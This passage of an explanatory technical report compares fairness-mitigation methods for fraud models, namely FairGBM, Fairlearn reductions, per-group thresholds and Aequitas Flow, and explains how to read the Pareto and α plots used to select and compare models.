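A model can satisfy a constraint on the gap in false positive rates by lowering one group's rate or raising another's. The constraint's gradient pushes down the scores of honest people in the group with the highest rate and pushes up those of honest people in the other groups. The prediction loss counteracts this upward push but doesn't rule out an increase. A bank that uses FairGBM should check whether false positives fell in the worse-off group or rose in the better-off one.

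The theoretical guarantee applies to a model that uses a random number of trees for each prediction. Cruz and colleagues found that using all the trees every time gave similar results, with the advantage that the same application always gets the same score.

### FairGBM's results in 2022

Cruz and colleagues compared FairGBM with ordinary LightGBM and with Fairlearn's reductions on the five Folktables tasks and on a private set of more than 500,000 real bank applications. They trained 100 models per method and chose among them with a weighted average of performance and fairness. On ACSIncome, where fairness meant equal false negative rates for men and women, a 75% weight on accuracy gave these test results:

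| Method | Fairness (100% = equal) | Accuracy | Hours to train all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 74.6% | 81.1% | 4.6 |
| FairGBM | 99.3% | 81.7% | 9.9 |
| Fairlearn, exponentiated gradient | 93.8% | 81.6% | 99.4 |
| Fairlearn, grid search | 65.8% | 81.8% | 43.8 |

FairGBM also did best on ACSEmployment, and tied with one or both of the Fairlearn methods on the other three tasks. On the bank's data, the team allowed at most 5% false positives and compared the rates for applicants under 50 with those for older applicants. With a 95% weight on catching fraud, LightGBM caught 67.3% of it with a fairness of 36%, while FairGBM caught 66.6% with a fairness of 80%. That is a large gain in fairness, and the drop in fraud caught was too small to be statistically significant, but outsiders can't repeat the test because the data is private.

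The method works only with gradient boosting and takes about twice as long to train as LightGBM. It also enforces its constraint at a cut-off of 0.5, so the groups' rates may diverge at other cut-offs. A fraud team that wants to cap false positives at 5% can add the cap as another constraint, as Cruz and colleagues did, so that 0.5 becomes the right cut-off.

### Fairlearn's reductions

Fairlearn's two algorithms apply the same kind of constraint during training without changing the learning algorithm. They turn the constrained problem into a series of ordinary classification problems that weight some errors more heavily than others, and train a new classifier on each. Grid search tries a set of multipliers and keeps the single classifier with the best trade-off. Exponentiated gradient adjusts the multipliers after each round and combines the resulting classifiers into a randomized one. Both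 work with almost any binary classifier, so they are the natural choice for a team that can't switch to boosted trees.

Training takes longer because every round trains a full model. Exponentiated gradient also produces a randomized predictor, which, as Fairlearn's *Mitigation* guide explains, can give different outputs for identical data, so two identical applications to a bank might get different answers. It returns yes-or-no decisions without a score, so the bank can't move the cut-off afterward to meet a cap on false positives. Cruz and colleagues left it out of their fraud test for this reason. They did test grid search, but with a 75% weight on performance it caught only 23.7% of fraud, compared with 65.9% for FairGBM. Each run of the two algorithms had a budget of ten models, and a larger budget might have helped them.

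### Moving each group's threshold

Threshold methods don't change the model and are the easiest to add to an existing system. Group Threshold sets a separate cut-off for each group so that every group reaches a chosen rate, such as a false positive rate of 10%.

In the two-group example, suppose the user raises group B's threshold until its false positives fall from 54 to 27. The number of real cases the model finds in B also falls, from 36 to 27. Nothing changes for group A.

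| Metric | Disparity before | Passes at τ = 0.8? | Disparity after | Passes at τ = 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 1.43 | No | 0.86 | Yes |
| Share of the flagged | 0.86 | Yes | 0.51 | No |
| False positive rate | 2.0 | No | 1.0 | Yes |
| False negative rate | 1.0 | Yes | 1.375 | No |
| False discovery rate | 1.4 | No | 1.17 | Yes |
| False omission rate | 1.05 | Yes | 1.35 | No |

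The new threshold reverses every verdict. The false positive rates are now equal at 5%, but the model misses 55% of the real cases in B and 40% of those in A. This is an improvement if a flag leads to a fine, but it creates a new problem if a flag leads to an offer of help.

A smaller threshold change would pass both error-rate tests if it removed the necessary 21 false positives and lost no more than six real cases. At this example's rate of three false positives removed for each real case lost, it would lose seven, one too many. But the rate may well be better at first, because the model's positive predictions are least certain for people just above the old threshold.

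Balanced Group Threshold also keeps an overall limit. The model made 99 false positives before the change, 6.9% of everyone with a negative label. If the bank keeps that total and requires equal false positive rates, false positives in B fall from 54 to 37 and those in A rise from 45 to 62, so 17 more honest people in A are flagged and 17 fewer in B. The limit can instead be a share of people to flag, which suits a team that can investigate only a limited number of cases.

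Both methods require a person's group to pick the threshold. The Alan Turing Institute's *Equalised Odds Post-Processing* page warns that this information may be unavailable or that using it may be illegal. The bank knows its applicants' ages, but it should establish whether it can legally use them before spending time on these methods. Accuracy can also fall. According to Fairlearn's guide, accuracy is often significantly lower with its own threshold tool, which enforces its criteria exactly.

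### Combining methods

Flow lets users chain methods from different stages. In the preprint, Jesus and colleagues start with PrevalenceSampling, which balances the training rows. FairGBM trains on the result and scores the validation rows. BalancedGroupThreshold then uses those scores, the true labels and the groups to choose cut-offs that flag 40% of people overall and give the groups equal true positive rates. The journal version shows only the FairGBM step.

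Adding steps doesn't necessarily make a model fairer. Once each group has its own threshold, the thresholds determine the groups' final rates, and the earlier steps matter only by affecting how well the scores rank people within each group. The equality FairGBM achieved at a cut-off of 0.5 may no longer hold. A useful comparison is therefore ordinary LightGBM with the same thresholds. If it does as well, the bank can drop the other two steps.

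The preprint's code also applies the thresholds to the validation rows it used to choose them. The groups will look almost perfectly equal there, because the method chose the thresholds to equalize them on those rows. The README's version of the chain, which flags 10% of people and equalizes false positive rates, applies the thresholds to the test rows and gives a more realistic result.

### What the documentation leaves out

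Some of these facts are hard to find without reading the original papers, and the problem isn't unique to Aequitas. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) checked the online documentation of 20 mitigation methods, 13 from AIF360, four from Fairlearn and three from smaller packages. The documentation showed at which stage each method works, but for 13 methods it didn't make clear what kinds of sensitive attribute the method can handle, such as one with more than two groups or several attributes at once. The unclear cases included Fairlearn's reductions, which Flow uses.

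Only five of the 20 methods had documentation that clearly stated whether they guarantee a given level of fairness. For ten others, a reader would need advanced knowledge to work this out, and for the remaining five the information was missing. A user who assumes a guarantee may skip auditing the final model. Defrance and colleagues propose a standard information sheet for each method and have put 24 online.

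The Aequitas Flow README describes each method in about a sentence, which leaves gaps. The entry for Label Flipping doesn't mention that the method aims at equal prevalence, and the one for FairGBM refers to "pre-defined fairness constraints" without naming them. Fair-OBNC's only published test used one attribute with two groups. FairGBM can handle more than two groups, but Cruz and colleagues tested it with two. A bank that wants to compare five age bands should first try the methods on a small sample that includes all five.

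## Reading the results and testing a comparison

After a medium-sized run, the bank has up to 500 models, each with a fairness score and a performance score. Flow offers two plots of these results. The Pareto plot helps a practitioner choose one model to deploy, and the α plot helps a researcher judge whether one method beats another.

### Choosing a model from the Pareto plot

The function `plot_pareto()` draws each model as a point, with fairness on one axis and performance on the other. Only the models on the Pareto frontier are worth considering, because for every other model there is one that is at least as good on both metrics and better on one. Flow also highlights the frontier model with the best trade-off. "Best" needs a definition, and a simple one is a weighted average:

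score = α × performance + (1 − α) × fairness

The weight α runs from 0, where only fairness counts, to 1, where only performance does.

Suppose the bank's frontier has three models. Performance is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of fraud the model catches. Fairness is the lower of the two age groups' false positive rates (FPRs) divided by the higher, so 1 means equal rates.

| Model | TPR | FPR ratio | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 0.8 | Score at α = 0.95 |
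|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.425 | 0.500 | 0.538 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.665 | 0.554 | 0.499 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.550 | 0.520 | 0.505 |

A scores 0.07 higher than B on catching fraud but 0.55 lower on fairness. Its weighted score is therefore higher than B's only if 0.07α is greater than 0.55(1 − α), which means an α above about 0.89.

No value of α ranks C first. Yet C is on the frontier, and a bank that wanted to catch the most fraud with a ratio of at least 0.5 would choose it. In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) explain that varying α finds every model on the frontier if the frontier bulges outward along its whole length. They mostly saw that shape in their own data, but this frontier curves inward at C. A practitioner with a fixed minimum for fairness should choose the model directly from the plot and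 ignore the highlighted one.

### What α means in people

Suppose there are 10,000 honest applicants in each of two age groups, and 200 fraudulent applications. Models A and B both wrongly reject 5% of honest applicants overall, and the older group has the higher false positive rate.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest older applicants rejected | 769 | 541 |
| Honest younger applicants rejected | 231 | 459 |
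| Fraudulent applications caught | 110 | 96 |

Both models reject 1,000 honest people, but for each extra fraud it lets through, B moves about 16 wrongful rejections from older applicants to younger ones. Whether that is a good exchange is a value judgment, and α only records that judgment. Cruz and colleagues suggest that an organization might decide how much it would pay to avoid one more false positive in the disadvantaged group. If nobody can set that amount in advance, they suggest showing stakeholders all the Pareto-optimal models and letting them choose.

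Setting α to 0.5 counts one percentage point of fraud caught the same as one point on the fairness ratio, but the ratio often varies much more. In the 2021 study, the average test results of seven search methods ranged from 34% to 81% on fairness and only from 53% to 69% on fraud caught, so with equal weights, differences in fairness determine most comparisons.

The same study proposes a rule for setting the weight automatically:

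α = 0.5 × (mean fairness − mean performance) + 0.5

If the models average 0.45 on fairness and 0.15 on performance, α becomes 0.65, which favors performance, the metric on which they are doing worse. This is a sensible way to steer a search but a poor way to choose the final model, because the averages depend on which models the search happened to train, not on how much a wrongful rejection harms an applicant.

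### Comparing methods on the α plot

The α plot has α on the horizontal axis, the combined score on the vertical axis and a line for each method. A method that has the highest score only at the right-hand end is a good choice only for people who care little about fairness. If the lines cross, which method is better depends on α.

In the FairGBM experiments, Cruz and colleagues drew the same kind of plot, choosing each method's best model separately for each value of α. Their results on private bank data show how much the choice of α matters. The scores below are calculated from the average test results.

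| α | LightGBM: fairness | LightGBM: fraud caught | LightGBM: score | FairGBM: fairness | FairGBM: fraud caught | FairGBM: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 78.4% | 55.8% | 67.1 | 90.1% | 64.7% | 77.4 |
| 0.75 | 66.6% | 61.1% | 62.5 | 87.5% | 65.9% | 71.3 |
| 0.95 | 36.0% | 67.3% | 65.7 | 80.2% | 66.6% | 67.3 |

FairGBM leads at all three weights, but its lead shrinks from ten points to less than two. LightGBM's fairness ranges from 36% to 78%, even though every figure comes from the same pool of 100 ordinary models. Comparing FairGBM at α = 0.5 with LightGBM tuned only for performance would make the fairness gain look more than four times as large as it is.

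Ordinary models selected with fairness in mind can be a strong baseline, and a new mitigation method should have to beat them. In the 2021 study, Cruz and colleagues searched over five types of model and several levels of undersampling on a similar bank dataset. When they searched for performance alone, the selected models caught 68.4% of fraud with a fairness of 35.2%. When they also searched for fairness, the models caught 64.0% with a fairness of 74.2%, without extra training. On average, the models from the second search approved 411 more honest older applicants a month.

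### The fairness ratio and the confidence intervals

Neither the journal paper nor the README gives Flow's formula for the fairness ratio. The paper's plot labels it only "Pred. Eq.", for predictive equality. The 2021 study, which shares the authors Saleiro and Pedro Bizarro with the Flow paper, divides the lowest group false positive rate by the highest. Flow may well do the same. Users can check by calculating the ratio from one model's saved predictions.

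Like the 80% rule, this ratio doesn't depend on how high the rates are. It also can't exceed 1, so chance makes fair models look unfair. If a model has a true false positive rate of 5% in both groups, and the test set has 2,000 honest applicants from each, the measured ratio would average about 0.9, and 0.85 would not be unusual. With five age bands instead of two, the average would be lower.

Jesus and colleagues write that the α plot includes confidence intervals, but they don't explain the calculation. The FairGBM paper describes one method in detail:

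1. Draw 20 models at random from the 100 trained with a method.
2. Pick the one with the best combined score on the validation data.
3. Record its score on the test data.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and use the spread of the scores as the interval.

This method measures how much the result would vary by chance in the hyperparameter search for someone who trained only 20 models. It uses the same test applicants every time, so it doesn't measure how much the result depends on who applied that month. If Flow uses this method, two lines with narrow, separate bands could still swap places on next month's applications.

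The bank can estimate the second kind of luck from its saved predictions by resampling the test applicants and recalculating both models' results each time. The margin of error on the TPR depends mainly on the number of fraud cases. With 1,500 cases, the margin on each model's TPR is about 2.5 percentage points, so A's seven-point lead over B is convincing. With 150 cases, the margin is about eight points and the lead could be chance.

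### Choosing on validation data and reporting on test data

The best of 500 models wins partly by luck, so its validation score is likely to be too high even if the bank made no mistake. The bank should therefore report the chosen model's result on the test rows, with the cut-off already fixed. Cruz and colleagues did this in 2021, fixing each model's cut-off on the validation data, as a bank would have to before deployment.

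Test results aren't always worse than validation results. In the FairGBM experiments, the fairness of the LightGBM models chosen at α = 0.75 rose from 58.0% on the validation month to 66.6% on the test month that followed. The drift between the two months happened to raise fairness, but it could as easily have lowered it.

The README doesn't state which rows `plot_pareto()` uses, so the bank should find out before it quotes a number from the plot. It also shouldn't pick another model if the test result is disappointing. That would make the test rows a second validation set, and the bank would need new data for an unbiased estimate.

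### What the Flow paper shows

The paper's evidence is one pair of example plots. The α plot compares LightGBM, FairGBM, oversampling, undersampling and thresholding on the Base version of the Bank Account Fraud data, with age as the sensitive attribute. Jesus and colleagues don't give a table of results, discuss which approach performed best or report how many models they trained.

One dataset and one attribute are enough to show that the software can run a comparison and plot the results. They aren't enough to rank the methods, and the paper doesn't claim to do so. The paper does claim that Flow makes experiments easier. This is plausible given how much code Flow replaces, but there is no user study to test it.

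### Why earlier comparisons disagreed

Researchers compared mitigation methods for years before Flow. Sorelle Friedler and others published *A Comparative Study of Fairness-Enhancing Interventions in Machine Learning* in 2019. Later researchers cite it for finding that splitting the data differently into training and test sets can meaningfully change a method's fairness. In 2021, Hemank Lamba, Kit Rodolfa and Rayid Ghani, a coauthor of both Aequitas papers, compared methods on real policy problems. They found that many methods gave inconsistent results, but that setting a separate threshold for each group reliably removed disparities.

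In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, André Cruz and Moritz Hardt also found that no other method they tested offered a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than thresholds. They traced earlier claims to the contrary to two errors, comparing methods built on different underlying models and comparing methods that enforced fairness to different degrees.

The first objection applies to the 2021 study of hyperparameter search. Cruz and colleagues added Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient method to their search, but applied it to single decision trees, while the search could also choose LightGBM. Only one exponentiated gradient model reached the frontier. This may be more because single trees are weak than because the method is flawed.

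Flow makes both errors easier to avoid, because a user can run thresholds, resampling and no mitigation on the same base model and compare them across all values of α. The user still has to set up the experiment that way. A plot comparing FairGBM with thresholds applied to a weaker model would look just as convincing.

### Rankings that change with the settings

Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, tested whether any single method is best. They started from an existing benchmark in which HSIC had ranked best of seven in-processing methods under one set of hyperparameters. HSIC penalizes statistical dependence on the sensitive attribute. They reran the seven methods on seven datasets with seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and neural network design, and varied the random seed and the strength of each method.

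On UCI Adult, HSIC did best under the benchmark's settings, but two other methods matched or beat it under different settings. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the leading methods failed to train properly, and two methods that had looked mediocre gave good results. HSIC also lost its advantage on the two smallest datasets. It estimates dependence by comparing pairs of people within a batch, and batches are small when the dataset is small.

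When Ganesh and colleagues kept only each method's Pareto-optimal runs, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were on German Credit. They judged this from plots, and they selected runs across random seeds as well as settings, so luck may explain some of the similarity between methods. The methods were also neural network techniques that are not on Flow's list. Even so, the result is a good reason to distrust any ranking based on default settings.

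Flow's search addresses this problem by tuning every method and giving each the same number of trials. The results can still depend on the seed or the split. A configuration has one random seed, so the bank would have to run several experiments to see whether the ranking holds. The search also doesn't cover choices made before the data reaches Flow. For example, one of the seven methods did badly nearly everywhere except on the dataset with the fewest categorical features, possibly because the benchmark converted each category into a separate column.

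If several methods tie, the choice can depend on other differences, such as training time. On a census income task, a model took about 7 minutes to train with the fastest method and nearly 10 with HSIC, a difference of more than two hours over 50 trials. Methods also differ in how arbitrary their decisions are. Ganesh and colleagues measured the share of people whose prediction changes from one similarly accurate model to another. On UCI Adult, it was 17% with no mitigation, 30% with the fastest method and 47% with an adversarial one. Neither of Flow's plots shows this, but the bank can count how many applicants get different decisions from A and B.

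### Who gains and who loses

Methods other than FairGBM can also close a gap at one group's expense. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) examined how eight mitigation methods affected each group. They combined five datasets, their sensitive attributes and four types of model into 32 single-attribute tasks, and ran each method 20 times per task on new random splits. In these tasks, a positive prediction is favorable to the person, such as a good credit rating, unlike a fraud flag.

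The table gives the share of the 256 combinations of method and task in which a rate changed significantly.

| Rate | Fell for the privileged group | Rose for the privileged group | Rose for the unprivileged group | Fell for the unprivileged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 52.0% | 7.4% | 64.1% | 3.1% |
| True positive rate | 50.8% | 7.4% | 55.5% | 4.3% |
| False positive rate | 45.7% | 6.6% | 60.9% | 2.7% |

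Earlier studies of images and text had found "leveling down", where mitigation made results worse for everyone. Chen and colleagues instead found that mitigation shifted selections from the privileged group to the unprivileged group. For example, reweighting the training data lowered the privileged group's average selection rate from 48.9% to 44.6% and raised the unprivileged group's from 34.8% to 38.5%.

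They count a higher false positive rate as a benefit to a group, because more of its members get the favorable outcome. That is doubtful in lending, where a false positive can be a loan that the borrower can't repay. They also took the settings for most of their models from earlier studies, so a wider search might have found models that helped one group while harming the other less.

When an organization fixes the total number of positive decisions, any gain for one group must come from another. Chen and colleagues tried applying one method only to the unprivileged group, which kept the privileged group's benefits intact. Compared with applying the method to everyone, this raised the overall selection rate by an average of one percentage point, or 200 more positive decisions per 20,000 people. An organization able to make more positive decisions could accept that increase, if the law lets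 it treat the groups differently.

Flow's plots combine the groups into one number, so they don't show the transfer. Before choosing B, the bank should run the audit on both models and look at the 228 additional younger applicants it would turn away.

### Other ways to search

*Fairkit-learn* (2022) automated this kind of search before Flow did. It extended scikit-learn and AIF360 so that users could evaluate thousands of models on two metrics at once and explore the Pareto-optimal ones in an interactive view. The Flow paper's comparison table lists AIF360 as having no model selection and omits Fairkit-learn. Flow's claim to fill a gap is therefore stronger for its common interface and its comparison of methods than for model selection.

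Fairband, the main search method in the 2021 study, saves computation by abandoning weak candidates early. In its widest round, it trains 81 configurations on about 1% of the training data, keeps the best 27 for a larger sample, and continues narrowing until one remains, which it trains on all the data. With typical settings, it evaluates about six times as many configurations as random search using the same amount of computation. The risk of discarding a good model early is greatest when the outcome is rare. One percent of that study's training data contained only around 50 fraud cases, so Fairband could reject a model based on very little evidence. Random search with full training, which Flow offers, is slower but avoids this risk.

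### Use by other researchers

Around September 2025, ecosyste.ms counted 49 code repositories and two packages that depend on Aequitas. As with the downloads, many of them may use only the audit. The Fair-OBNC study isn't independent evidence, since its first author and Jesus also co-wrote the Flow paper.

Comparisons by outside teams would be especially useful because Feedzai researchers developed FairGBM and Fair-OBNC, as well as much of the framework used to compare them with other methods. A team with no method of its own in the comparison would have less reason to favor particular search ranges, datasets or values of α.
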